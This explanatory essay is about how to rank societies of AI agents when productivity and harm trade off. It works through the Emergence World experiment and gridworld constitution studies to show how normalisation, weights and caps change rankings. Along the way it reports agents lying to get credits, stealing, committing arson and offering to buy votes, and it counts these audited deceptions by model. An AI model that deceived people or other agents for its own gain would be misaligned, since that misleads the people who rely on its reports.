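# How to Rank Societies of AI Agents When Productivity and Harm Trade Off

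## What an agent society is and what there is to rank

An agent society is a group of AI agents that share an environment, act over many steps and affect one another. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a set of tools. It receives a description of its situation, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again. Agents affect one another when the actions of each change what the others can do next, for example when one agent pays another, votes against it or sets fire to its house. Ten agents working separately on ten machines are not a society.

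Researchers have built such groups since 2023. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares its platform with two earlier projects. Smallville, a simulated town from Stanford University, ran its agents for one to seven simulated days. In Project Sid, the company Altera ran agents inside the video game Minecraft for four hours. By June 2026 general science magazines were covering the subject, including Shaastra in *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). The interest is partly practical. Companies want to leave groups of agents running for weeks to handle customer service or manage infrastructure, and anyone choosing between two such groups needs a way to judge which did better.

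### Why the results come as a list

An ordinary benchmark gives a model a set of tasks, each with a test of success, and scores the model by the share it completes. An agent society often has no such task. In May 2026, Emergence AI, a startup in New York, published a much-discussed experiment with five societies. Its announcement, *Emergence World*, explains that each agent had goals tied to its role but that the environment as a whole had none. The agents' instructions did name an ultimate goal, to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", but nobody can score that numerically.

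The agents had no task to score, so Akkil and colleagues, who work at the company, report eleven Agent World Indicators. These cover the number of agents alive at the end, crimes, voting, the range of places and of tools in common use, public writing, relationships between agents, the distribution and movement of money, new articles in the constitution, deception and similar misconduct through speech, and tools the agents built. They call this a "deliberately partial scorecard" and give no overall score.

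The indicators are hard to average because they share no unit, and for some of them more is not better. The paper treats 55 to 85% of votes in favour as healthy, so the Claude world, with 98% in favour over 332 votes, is above the healthy range. The paper also warns that a fast-growing constitution may be a sign of overregulation. Measures of inequality are undefined for a world in which every agent has died. Even within the relationships indicator, the paper reports the density, variety and evenness of ties separately instead of averaging them, because a society can have many ties of few kinds.

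The list of indicators has also changed. Before the paper appeared, Emergence AI wrote in the public code repository for *Emergence World* that research at this scale has "no single yardstick", and it named nine indicators. The paper has eleven. One of the two additions covers deception, and the Claude world, which recorded no crimes, ranks last on it.

### The Emergence World experiment

The experiment ran five worlds in parallel, each with ten agents, for 15 days. Four worlds each used one model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, or GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth, the Mixed world, had two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Gemini and three on Grok. The worlds were otherwise identical, with the same map of more than 40 places, ten roles, rules, starting money and catalogue of over 120 tools.

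An agent died only if its energy reached zero or it was removed by vote. Energy ran down constantly, and recharging cost credits, the local currency. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting recent achievements to the others, who voted on the grants. Agents could also ask for a gift or steal. They governed themselves through proposals at a town hall, which needed 70% approval and could change the constitution, create a new agent or remove an existing one.

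The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but every agent had tools for punching, stealing and setting buildings on fire, each with a notice that the act was criminal. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas". Some roles also encouraged conflict; the conflict mediator, for example, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict". The crime figures therefore show how each group behaved under these conditions, and might have been different in an environment with fewer opportunities for crime and less encouragement of conflict.

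Four of the outcomes are enough to show that ranking is difficult. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's announcement, and the other columns come from the paper.

| World | Agents alive at the end (of 10) | Crimes | Public posts | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 249 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 281 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 360 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 18 | 4 |
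| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

A crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson; failed attempts do not count. The total depends on the tally used, with 237 violations for the Mixed world in the paper's breakdown by agent and 352 crimes in the announcement. Public posts are blog articles and notes on a shared billboard. They are only a rough measure of output because nobody asked these societies to produce anything in particular, though a reviewing program rejected blog articles that were too short or had too little substance.

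The deception column took the most work to compile. A language model searched all 70,489 logged actions and flagged suspected lies, and the authors then checked each flag against the simulation's records. In a typical case, an agent begs for a credit, saying it has none left and is about to shut down, while the ledger shows credits in its account. Claude's count of 18 excludes 11 other flags from two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to test the others. The agents had declared that these were experiments.

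The low numbers in the bottom two rows are easy to misread because both worlds died out early. The Grok world lasted about four days. In the GPT-5-mini world, the agents neglected the actions that would have kept them alive, and all were dead within seven days. Dead agents can't commit crimes or lie, so the GPT-5-mini agents' apparent good conduct is partly a result of their early deaths.

Each row describes a society, not a model. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves and in 0.4% in the Mixed world. Claude agents committed no violations in their own world and three in the Mixed one, all by a single agent against a neighbour who had twice burned down its home. These shifts are suggestive at most, because there was only one mixed group, with two or three agents per model, but they are reason enough not to read the Claude row as a rating of Claude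 itself.

Akkil and colleagues decline to give such grades. They ran each configuration several times and published one representative run per world. The general character of each world stayed the same across runs, but the exact numbers varied. They also chose the models largely for cost. "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" mark the cheaper versions of a model family, and the vendors' flagship models might have behaved differently.

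Emergence AI planned to use stronger models for a second season: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. That season was under way by July, according to Journal du Net's interview with the company's chief executive, *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), and results came out in September. *AI模拟实验现失控行为* (杨) describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days under staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. In one case, agents accepted a false report without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that agents developed their own language, which made as many as half of the messages in some worlds indecipherable. The table from May doesn't measure this. Its numbers describe early 2026, and they are useful because they are public and because different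 measures favor different societies.

### The best world depends on the column

Claude and Gemini tie for first on survival. Claude ranks first on crime, GPT-5-mini second and Gemini last. The Mixed world leads on posts, although seven of its ten agents died. GPT-5-mini is best on deception and Claude is worst. Every world except Grok is first or tied for first in at least one column, and every world except Mixed is last or tied for last in at least one.

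A headline can therefore fit one column of results but not another. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) had a headline that called Claude the safest, and the crime column supports that. A reader who cares most about being told the truth would hesitate to agree after seeing the 18 deceptions.

To put the societies in a single order, a ranker has to add something that is not in the table. Some of the confusion about what to add comes from two similar-sounding words. Outcomes, the columns of the table, are *incommensurable* when they have no common unit of value. Crimes and posts are incommensurable because no number of posts equals a theft in the way that 100 cents equal a dollar. Two societies, each a row of the table, are *incomparable* when the chosen method neither ranks one above the other nor ranks them as equal, so the same pair may be comparable under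 another method.

Societies can be comparable even when their outcomes are incommensurable, as survivors, crimes and posts are because they have no common unit. The Claude world has more survivors, fewer crimes and more posts than the Grok world, so someone who cares only about those three outcomes can rank Claude above Grok without converting one into another. Claude and Mixed are harder to compare because Claude has more survivors and fewer crimes but Mixed has more posts. A method that requires one society to do better on every outcome leaves this pair incomparable, which is different from a tie. If the two worlds were tied, one extra post in the Claude world would put it ahead. Under this method it would not, because Claude would have 250 posts and Mixed would still have 360.

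One society *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Claude dominates Grok if the outcomes are survivors, crimes and posts. It no longer does if deceptions are also counted, because Claude has 18 and Grok has 4.

Most published rankings instead use a *composite index*, a single number calculated from several outcomes. The ranker first puts the outcomes on a common scale, which is called normalisation. Suppose a ranker divides the number of survivors by 10 and the number of posts by 360, the highest total, and averages the results. Gemini then ranks first with 0.89, despite having the most crime, because the formula doesn't include crime. Claude scores 0.85, Mixed 0.65, and the two extinct worlds close to zero.

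The index multiplies each normalised outcome by a number called its *weight*. In the plain average, both weights are 0.5. If the ranker gives survival 0.2 and posts 0.8, the Mixed world moves to the top with 0.86, ahead of Gemini with 0.82 and Claude with 0.75, although nothing in the worlds has changed. The experiment didn't produce either set of weights.

*Substitutability* is the degree to which a good result on one outcome can offset a bad result on another. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, one surviving agent counts as much as exactly nine posts, so the Mixed world's lead of 79 posts over Gemini more than offsets its seven deaths. A different rule could rank worlds by survivors and use posts only to break ties, in which case no number of posts would lift Mixed above Gemini. Many people will find it strange to equate one agent with nine posts, but the formula does so whether or not its author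 worked that out.

### The choices, in order

Anyone ranking the five worlds, or any other agent societies, has to make the following choices. Later choices depend on earlier ones, and the fifth and sixth are ways to avoid the second.

1. Which outcomes count, and on what scale? Leaving out deception takes away the only column in which Claude is last. Dividing crimes by days or by living agents would also change how the short-lived Grok world looks beside Gemini.
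2. What weight does each outcome get? The test of a set of weights is the exchange rate it implies, such as nine posts for one agent's survival.
3. How far can output make up for harm? In a weighted sum it can always do so, given enough of it. Other formulas make each further crime harder to offset.
4. Is there a harm limit, a level of harm that disqualifies a society whatever its output? A limit of 100 crimes would remove Gemini, Mixed and Grok before anyone counted a post. It would also keep GPT-5-mini, where everyone died, unless a second limit covered deaths.
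5. Can the ranking do without exact weights? Dominance needs none, and some methods work with partial information, for instance that survival matters more than posts. The price is usually a partial ranking, which orders some pairs and leaves others incomparable.
6. Should each outcome vote instead? Every column already puts the worlds in an order, and a voting rule can combine the orders without using the sizes of the gaps. Gemini's 683 crimes would then count no more heavily against it than 353 would, since either figure is the highest in the column.
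7. How much of the result is chance? One published run per world cannot show how often a Claude society would come through 15 days without a crime, or how often a Gemini society would collapse.
8. What verdict should the ranker publish, and what will it encourage? Developers who know the formula can build towards it, and a formula that pays for posts will get posts.

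## Choosing the outcomes and putting them on comparable scales

Before setting any weights, a ranker has to decide which outcomes to count, over what period to measure them, and which values represent the best and worst possible scores. Each of these choices can change which society ranks higher.

### Totals or rates

The Gemini world had 683 crimes in total, almost four times the Grok world's 183, but Gizmodo pointed out that the Gemini agents had 15 days to reach their total and the Grok agents only four. One way to correct for this is to divide by agent-days, where one agent-day is one agent alive for one day. Ten Gemini agents over 15 days make 150 agent-days, which gives a rate of 4.6 crimes per agent-day. If all ten Grok agents lived for the full four days, they had 40 agent-days, and their rate is also 4.6.

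That assumption could be wrong in either direction. If some Grok agents died on the second or third day, the true rate was higher. But in a daily log published by Akkil and colleagues, Grok agents act on six calendar dates, the first probably only a partial day. Ten agents over six full days would bring the rate down to about 3. The safest reading is that the two worlds were about equally criminal while they lasted.

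A third option is to divide crimes by the number of actions. Gemini agents broke the rules in 5.3% of their actions and Grok agents in 4.6%, so Gemini is again slightly worse. This rate describes how an agent tends to behave when it acts, while crimes per agent-day describe what a day in that society is like. The total number of crimes matters to whoever has to repair the damage, but it is a poor basis for comparing societies that ended at different times, because a society that ends early has less time to accumulate crimes.

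Akkil and colleagues chose running totals so that bursts and plateaus would stay visible. In the Mixed world the curve rises and then flattens, which they read as either saturation or growing restraint. Their earlier announcement suggests a simpler explanation, that fewer agents were left to commit crimes. The count levelled off at 352 after 8 April, when seven of the ten agents died. A graph of crimes per living agent would help to distinguish restraint from a smaller population.

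Rates also change the comparison of deception. The Claude world had 18 verified lies, more than four times the Grok world's four, but the rates were close, at 0.12 and 0.10 per agent-day.

### Which harms count, and who checked them

The deception column, in which Claude comes last, depends on several decisions about what to accept as a lie.

The model that searched the logs was Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Akkil and colleagues checked its flags, they sorted them as follows:

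| World | Flags | Confirmed lies | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the classifier's false alarms were true accusations. One Gemini agent complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the classifier flagged the complaint as fabricated, although both crimes are in the records. Truthful accusations are common where crime is common, so an unaudited count of flags would penalize a violent world for its agents' honest complaints as well as for the crimes themselves.

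Claude and Mixed had almost the same count before the audit, but afterwards Claude had 18 lies and Mixed had 12. If all nine of the Mixed world's uncheckable claims were false, Mixed would have 21 and the order would reverse. Counting the declared experiments as well would put Claude ahead again. The unit of counting also matters, because an agent that sends the same false plea to five neighbours gets five flags. Claude's 29 flags come from only about six episodes.

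A ranker must also decide whether to count attempts, which the crime column leaves out. In the Grok world, agents made roughly 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but the audit confirmed only one completed trade there, a vote for a vote with no credits involved. No bribe went through in any world. A ranker interested in the agents' dispositions would count the offers, which would make Grok look corrupt, but they would add almost nothing to a ranking based on damage done.

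All these figures are minimums. Technical failures left up to 200 actions unclassified in each of the Claude and Grok worlds, and the classifier belongs to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world, which may have made it more lenient there.

### Checking the count itself

Crimes should be easier to count than lies because each one leaves a tool-call record. Even so, the total number of crimes in the Mixed world is 352 in the announcement and 237 in the paper.

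The 237 is the sum of three columns in the paper's table of individual agents: 24 thefts, 55 arsons and 158 other violations. According to the table's caption, only punches, arson and theft count, but the three violations listed for Kade, one of the two Claude agents, are two thefts and one act of intimidation. Flora, a Gemini agent, has 28 arsons in the table and 56 in an appendix of the same paper. Adding the missing 28 would bring the total to 265, well short of 352. Akkil and colleagues do not reconcile the figures.

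The choice between 352 and 237 crimes for the Mixed world can affect a ranking. Suppose the earlier plain average of survivors and posts also includes a crime score, which runs from 1 for no crimes to 0 for the worst world. With 352 crimes, Mixed scores 0.595 and Gemini 0.594, which is effectively a tie. With 237, Mixed leads clearly, 0.65 to 0.59. The paper also gives the classifier's unaudited totals, 600 for Mixed and 1,018 for Gemini, which include attempts, lies and mentions of crimes. Mistaking these totals for crime counts would put Gemini ahead, 0.59 to 0.57.

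### One word for several measures

A problem is harder to notice when the measure changes but its label stays the same. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared three ways to govern groups of six agents: no constitution, a constitution the agents wrote and voted on themselves, and one that an automated search had found beforehand. The groups played three games. In the gridworld, two teams gather materials for building projects and can attack or steal. In the public goods game, each agent receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies and shares out equally. Agents can also pay to punish one another. In the trading game, agents exchange resources to reach private goals.

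The same index, the Stability Score, rates all three games. It adds productivity (weight 0.5) and survival (0.3) and subtracts conflict (0.2). In the gridworld, conflict means attacks and thefts. For the other two games, the paper contains two definitions:

| Game | Conflict in the main text | Conflict in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | How often conflict occurs | Attacks and thefts divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1 |
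| Public goods | Free-riding within a team | Tokens spent on punishment, as a share of all tokens |
| Trading | Free-riding within a team | Deceptive proposals and rejections, as a share of all proposals |

In the public goods game, the two definitions of conflict are close to opposites, because the first counts free-riding and the second counts the punishment of free-riding. A group in which everyone keeps their tokens and punishes nobody would have a great deal of conflict by the first definition and none by the second. The instructions for the automated search used the second. In the trading game, an agent that sensibly turns down a bad offer adds to the conflict figure.

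Productivity has the same problem. For the public goods game, the main text measures it by how much of the pool the agents use, while the appendix uses their average wealth. In one version of the game, the pool shrinks to 0.75 of what the agents put in, so a group that contributes everything is the most productive by the first measure and the poorest by the second.

Recomputing a single row can reveal this sort of problem. Niranjani and colleagues list conflict as zero in every trading run. One run without a constitution had a productivity of 0.727, and a third of its agents survived, so with no conflict its score should be 0.46. The published score is 0.409, which corresponds to a conflict level of about 0.27.

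Despite these problems, a comparison can still be valid within one game if the experimenters applied one definition throughout, but not between games. A conflict level of 0.2 might mean two thefts in one game and a fifth of all offers refused in another.

### Outcomes with no good direction, or no value

The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* recommends adjusting every indicator so that a higher score means better performance. For crimes, the ranker only has to reverse the sign of the count. Akkil and colleagues treat 55 to 85% of votes in favour of proposals as healthy, so for this indicator the ranker has to devise a scoring curve that peaks in the middle.

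The choice of curve greatly affects the score of the Claude world, which has 98% approval. If more agreement is always better, it scores 0.98. If every society in the healthy band scores 1 and the score falls evenly to 0 at complete agreement, it scores 0.13. Akkil and colleagues want a band because proposals should be able to pass, but some dissent suggests real deliberation. They don't justify the particular limits they chose.

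A band with hard edges also magnifies small differences, because a society could get full marks at 56% approval and none at 54%. The announcement puts the Mixed world inside the healthy range, while the paper puts it near the lower limit, where gridlock begins. Lowering the score gradually at the edges reduces the problem, and leaving approval out of the index and reporting it separately avoids it.

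The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes, so their approval rate is undefined. Inequality is also undefined in the two extinct worlds. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. It was 0.48 for Claude, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.59 for Mixed.

Filling in the missing inequality scores with the average of the other worlds would give Grok and GPT-5-mini 0.53, making two societies with no living members look more equal than the Mixed world. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that most methods for filling gaps assume values are missing for reasons unrelated to what they would have been, but here they are missing because everyone died. Giving extinct worlds the worst possible inequality score is no better, since it penalises deaths that already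 count under survival. A ranker could instead compare all five worlds on a day when all of them had living agents, or report inequality only for worlds with survivors.

The comparison is rough even among the survivors, because the coefficient's maximum depends on the number of agents. By the usual formula, the maximum is 0.67 for three agents and 0.9 for ten. The Mixed world's 0.59 covers only the three agents left at the end, so it may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

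### Deaths that count twice

An index that includes both survivors and total posts penalises each death twice, once directly and once through the posts the dead agent would have written. Suppose all ten Mixed agents lived for 11 days, until the crime curve flattened, and three lived for another four. That gives 122 agent-days and about 3.0 posts per agent-day, against 1.9 for Gemini. The Mixed world's lead is then 28% in total posts but nearly 60% in posts per agent-day.

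In the public goods game, an overseer removes the poorest player every ten rounds, so over 40 rounds the six players are in the game for 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 and 40 rounds. That is 180 of a possible 240 player-rounds, or 75%. Productivity is exactly 0.750 in many of the runs that Niranjani and colleagues published for the evolved constitution, which tells everyone to contribute everything. The agents in those runs cooperated fully, and the removals account for the missing quarter. The removals also fix survival at one third in every public goods and trading run and at zero in every gridworld run, so survival's weight of 0.3 does not affect the ranking within any game.

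When two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the combined weight of both, as the European Commission and OECD handbook explains. Correlation alone doesn't settle whether two indicators measure the same thing. In an index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but each arguably measured something the other didn't.

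The best way to measure output in an agent society can depend on what the buyer wants. An operator who needs a certain amount of work done has good reason to use total output, which already reflects the work lost when agents die. The weight on survival should then cover only what is bad about a death apart from that lost work. Someone who wants to know how productive the agents were while alive should use output per agent-day and count deaths only in the survival measure.

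### What a death stands for, and how bad a crime is

For an operator, an agent's death in *Emergence World* is an outage. Whether it is also a loss for the agent is a separate moral question, and counting survivors doesn't settle it.

Other experiments use simulated deaths to represent human ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had six language-model agents play nations in an air conflict over 14 turns. Each strike on a civilian or partly civilian target carried an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical events: 64 for a commercial airport, 86 for a refugee camp, and 221 for a residential city. Drinkall treats these numbers only as relative indicators of harm. They measure how far a model will go in killing people, whereas the deaths in *Emergence World* measure whether agents keep themselves and one another running. A ranker shouldn't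 reuse the weight from one experiment in the other just because both outcomes are labelled "deaths".

Drinkall also separates how often harm occurs from how severe it is. Llama 3.1 chose 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.90. At least one such strike occurred in about two thirds, one third and one sixth of their runs, respectively. Strikes on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations were far more common, at 14.8 to 17.4 per simulation, with no significant difference between the models. Adding the two kinds together gives totals of 20.9, 18.3 and 15.7, which removes most of the contrast between the models even though civilian strikes are the clearest breaches of the laws of war.

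The crime column for the five worlds adds up different offenses, counting each as one crime. A punch counts the same as a fire that empties a building for four hours, or a theft that takes all the victim's credits, up to ten, in a world where agents need credits to recharge. Separate columns for violence, theft and arson would show more, but would require setting more weights later.

### Four ways to put a column on a common scale

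Once the columns are settled, the next choice is how to normalise them. The European Commission and OECD handbook describes nine methods. Four cover most of what a ranker of agent societies needs:

- **Min-max:** score = (value − worst) ÷ (best − worst), where best and worst are the extremes among the societies in the comparison. The best society gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
- **Fixed goalposts:** the same formula, but the ranker chooses the best and worst values in advance, for example from a target or an earlier year.
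- **Z-score:** score = (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation. This measures how many typical deviations a society is from the average. For harms, the sign has to be reversed.
- **Rank:** 1 for the best society, 2 for the next, and so on.

Here is the crime column under each method. The mean is 244 crimes and the standard deviation is 255. The goalposts are 0 and 300 crimes, where 300 equals two crimes per agent per day for ten agents over 15 days. Any count above 300 scores 0.

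| World | Crimes | Min-max | Fixed goalposts | Z-score (reversed) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | +0.96 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | +0.95 | 2 |
| Grok | 183 | 0.732 | 0.390 | +0.24 | 3 |
| Mixed | 352 | 0.485 | 0.000 | −0.42 | 4 |
| Gemini | 683 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −1.72 | 5 |

No method scores a worse world above a better one, but the methods differ in how far apart they place the worlds, and an index adds up those gaps. Under min-max scaling, Claude's advantage of two crimes over GPT-5-mini is almost zero. Under ranking, it counts as much as the 331-crime gap between Mixed and Gemini. Fixed goalposts put Grok much closer to the bottom and give Mixed and Gemini the same score.

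A simpler method, dividing every value by the highest, is safe for posts and survivors because zero means none. It fails on scales with an arbitrary zero. In the handbook's example, a country's index of temperature and humidity rises slightly from one year to the next if the temperature is in Celsius but falls slightly if it is in Fahrenheit. An index that includes agents' mood could also rise or fall depending on whether mood is rated from 0 to 10 or from −5 to 5.

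A benchmark that varies between settings can also hide a change in income. Niranjani and colleagues divide average wealth in the public goods game by what each player would earn if everyone contributed everything. That benchmark is 15 tokens a round when the pool is multiplied by 1.5 and 7.5 when it is multiplied by 0.75. Between these settings, average income under the evolved constitution fell from about 11 tokens a round to under 6, counting all six original players over all 40 rounds. Productivity stayed near 0.75 because the benchmark fell by about the same proportion. Constitutions can still be compared within one setting, where they share a benchmark, but the steady score across settings doesn't mean that the agents were equally well off.

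### A range or a cap is a hidden weight

In a weighted sum, one more crime changes the index by the weight divided by the range of the scale, so doubling the range has the same effect as halving the weight.

In two gridworld runs, the scale used for conflict determines which group ranks first. A group that wrote its own constitution completed 55% of its projects and had eight attacks or thefts, while a group without one completed 50% and had five. Conflict is the number of these events divided by ten, with an official weight of 0.2, so the scores are 0.115 and 0.150, and the group without a constitution wins. If Niranjani and colleagues had divided by 40 and kept the same weight, the scores would be 0.235 and 0.225, and the group with a constitution would win.

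The cap also limits the penalty to the first ten attacks, at 0.02 each, so a group with ten attacks gets the same conflict score as one with a hundred. None of the 30 gridworld runs reached the cap; the highest count was nine. In a more violent environment, the cap would erase most of the information about conflict. Among the five worlds, for example, it would give Grok, Mixed and Gemini the same conflict score, although Gemini had 500 more crimes than Grok.

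Min-max scaling takes its range from the lowest and highest observed values, so it can inflate small differences. The share of standard tools in common use was 82.1% in the Mixed world, 76.9% in Gemini and 72.6% in Claude. If only these three worlds are compared, Mixed scores 1 and Claude scores 0. Adding GPT-5-mini, at 21.4%, raises Claude's score to 0.84.

Extreme values have the opposite effect, because one very bad society compresses the differences among all the others. The European Commission guide suggests adjusting outliers so that they don't become unintended benchmarks, for instance by replacing an extreme value with the next highest. For crimes, this would lower Gemini's 683 to 352, the same as Mixed. This may be sensible for country statistics, where an extreme figure can be an error or a quirk of a small state, but in a comparison of harm the extreme figure may be the most important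 finding. A ranker should therefore confirm that it is a mistake before trimming it.

Taking logarithms is a gentler way to reduce the influence of large values, but it also involves a judgement about harm. Replacing each crime count with the logarithm of one plus the count, then applying min-max scaling, lowers GPT-5-mini's score from 0.997 to 0.83 for its two crimes, Grok's to 0.20 and Mixed's to 0.10. Each of the first few crimes now lowers the score far more than each of the later hundreds. This might suit someone who thinks the step from a peaceful society to a criminal one matters most, but it would not suit someone who has to pay for each burnt building.

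### Adding one society can reorder the others

Suppose a ranker compares only Claude, Gemini and Mixed on posts and crimes, using min-max scaling and equal weights. Claude has the fewest posts and the fewest crimes, so it gets 0 for posts and 1 for crimes, an average of 0.50. Mixed gets 1 for posts and 0.485 for crimes, an average of 0.74, and comes first.

Now the ranker adds GPT-5-mini, which wrote 12 posts before it died out. The bottom of the scale for posts drops from 249 to 12, and Claude's score for posts rises from 0 to 0.68. Claude's average becomes 0.84, so it overtakes Mixed, which still has 0.74. Their order changes even though neither world has changed and GPT-5-mini isn't a serious competitor for first place.

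This matters for any public table that grows as new models appear. The European Commission and OECD handbook describes the same instability when data for a new year arrive, because the old scores must be recalculated before they can be compared with the new ones. Z-scores have the same problem because each new model shifts the mean and the standard deviation. Ranks can also cause reversals, for reasons related to voting.

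Fixed goalposts prevent the problem. If the scales run from 0 to 500 for posts and from 0 to 1,000 for crimes, Claude scores 0.75 and Mixed scores 0.68, whichever other societies are in the table. But the choice of goalposts can still change the ranking. If the scale for posts runs from 200 to 400 instead, Mixed leads 0.72 to 0.62. Publishing the goalposts before the runs at least prevents a ranker from choosing them afterwards to suit a favourite.

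Some society will eventually go past a goalpost, for example by having 1,500 crimes when the score reaches 0 at 1,000. The ranker can then stop the score at 0, so that further crimes don't lower it, or let it go below 0, so that one very bad score can outweigh several good ones.

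## Setting weights and reading the exchange rates they imply

Once the outcomes share a scale, the ranker has to weight them. A weight such as 0.3 is hard to judge by itself, but weights imply exchange rates, such as how many thefts are as bad as a death, and most people have an opinion about those. The Stability Score is a good index for working out these rates, because its formula, the reasons for its weights and a test of whether the weights mattered are all published.

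### The experiment behind the Stability Score

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) introduced the score to compare sets of rules for a small agent society. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, act on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. Agents can gather material, deposit it, give it away and send messages. They can also attack, which eliminates the victim 25% of the time, or steal one unit of material, which works 40% of the time.

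Every ten turns, an Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least. Over 40 turns this removes four of the six agents, so at most a third can survive. The rule also gives agents a reason to harm each other, because setting a rival back protects an agent just as working harder does.

As a reminder, the formula is:

Stability Score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the average completion of the two projects, survival is the share of the six agents alive at the end, and conflict is the number of attacks and thefts, scaled to reach its maximum of 1 at ten incidents. If the result is negative, the score is zero. The highest possible score is 0.6 because the Overseer caps survival at a third.

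Kumar and colleagues compared four sets of rules, which they call constitutions. Zero-Sum tells agents to sabotage the other team, hoard material and look after themselves. HHH tells them to be helpful, harmless and honest, following principles from Anthropic. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third set, which has five rules, after reading a description of the game. The fourth came from an automated search, in which a language model rewrote the rules over 30 rounds and the search kept the best-scoring versions. The winning version has seven rules in strict order of priority. The first is to deposit useful material immediately, and the last is not to attack or steal unless attacked.

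| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Sum | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| HHH | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| LLM-generated | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

These are averages over ten runs. The HHH agents were peaceful but got little done, partly because 62% of their actions were messages or gifts, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules.

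The comparison between the last two sets is uneven because the search received the score of every version it tried. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt in their appendix describes the game without mentioning the score.

### What the weights are worth in wood

*Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) derives a general rule for exchange rates in indices of human well-being. The rate between two outcomes is the product of three terms: the ratio of their weights, the ratio of the slopes of their scales, and a term for substitutability. In a weighted sum the last term is 1, so the rate depends only on the weights and scales.

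Wood is a convenient currency for the gridworld. The shelter takes 150 units and makes up half of productivity, so finishing it adds 0.25 to the score, and each unit of wood adds one six-hundredth. Everything else follows by division:

| Event | Change in score | Equivalent in wood |
|---|---|---|
| One more agent survives | +0.05 | 30 units gained |
| One attack or theft | −0.02 | 12 units lost |
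| One attack that costs a survivor | −0.07 | 42 units lost |

A theft moves one unit of material from one agent to another, but it lowers the score as much as losing 12 units. That may be reasonable if thefts make agents stop cooperating. More surprisingly, a death lowers the score only as much as two and a half thefts, so a society that lost an agent would score higher than one that kept the agent but had three more thefts.

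Going from peace to maximum conflict lowers the score by 0.2, as much as a 0.4 drop in productivity. Losing all the agents lowers it by 0.3, as much as a 0.6 drop in productivity. A society that finished both projects, lost every agent and fought at the maximum would score 0.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.30, higher than the peaceful HHH society's 0.249. Kumar and colleagues define success in the game as finishing both projects with at least one member of each team alive, so by their definition the society that scores 0.30 has failed. The HHH society also fails, because it doesn't finish the projects, but it still has two living agents.

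Nobody has observed a society quite that bad with output that high, but part of the example has happened. Niranjani and colleagues used the same formula in a gridworld that lasted 80 turns, long enough for the Overseer to remove all six agents. In their best run, the agents completed both projects without any attacks or thefts, but none remained at the end. The score was 0.500, twice that of HHH. The longer game makes this a poor comparison of the two sets of rules, but the result does show how the formula trades survival against productivity. Two survivors add 0.1 to the score, the same as 20 percentage points of productivity.

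The floor at zero hides another exchange rate. Without it, Zero-Sum would score −0.069. A society with no survivors and maximum conflict must complete more than 40% of its projects to score above zero, so one that completes 39% ties with one that completes none. Kumar and colleagues defend the floor by saying that welfare economics normally assumes welfare can't be negative. Even if that assumption is reasonable, a ranker who wants to know which of two terrible societies was worse should remove the floor.

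The paper gives brief reasons for the weights. It connects productivity with utilitarianism, survival with the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off, and conflict with the principle that societies should discourage harm to others. These are reasons to include the three outcomes, but they don't lead to the specific weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The appeal to Rawls fits particularly badly because, as the paper describes his view, a society is only as good as the position of its worst-off member, whereas under these weights 30 units of wood can outweigh the survival term.

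### A robustness test that could not fail

Kumar and colleagues checked whether their ranking depended on the weights by varying the productivity weight from 0.4 to 0.6, the survival weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and the conflict weight from 0.1 to 0.3. All 27 combinations gave the same order: evolved, HHH, Zero-Sum.

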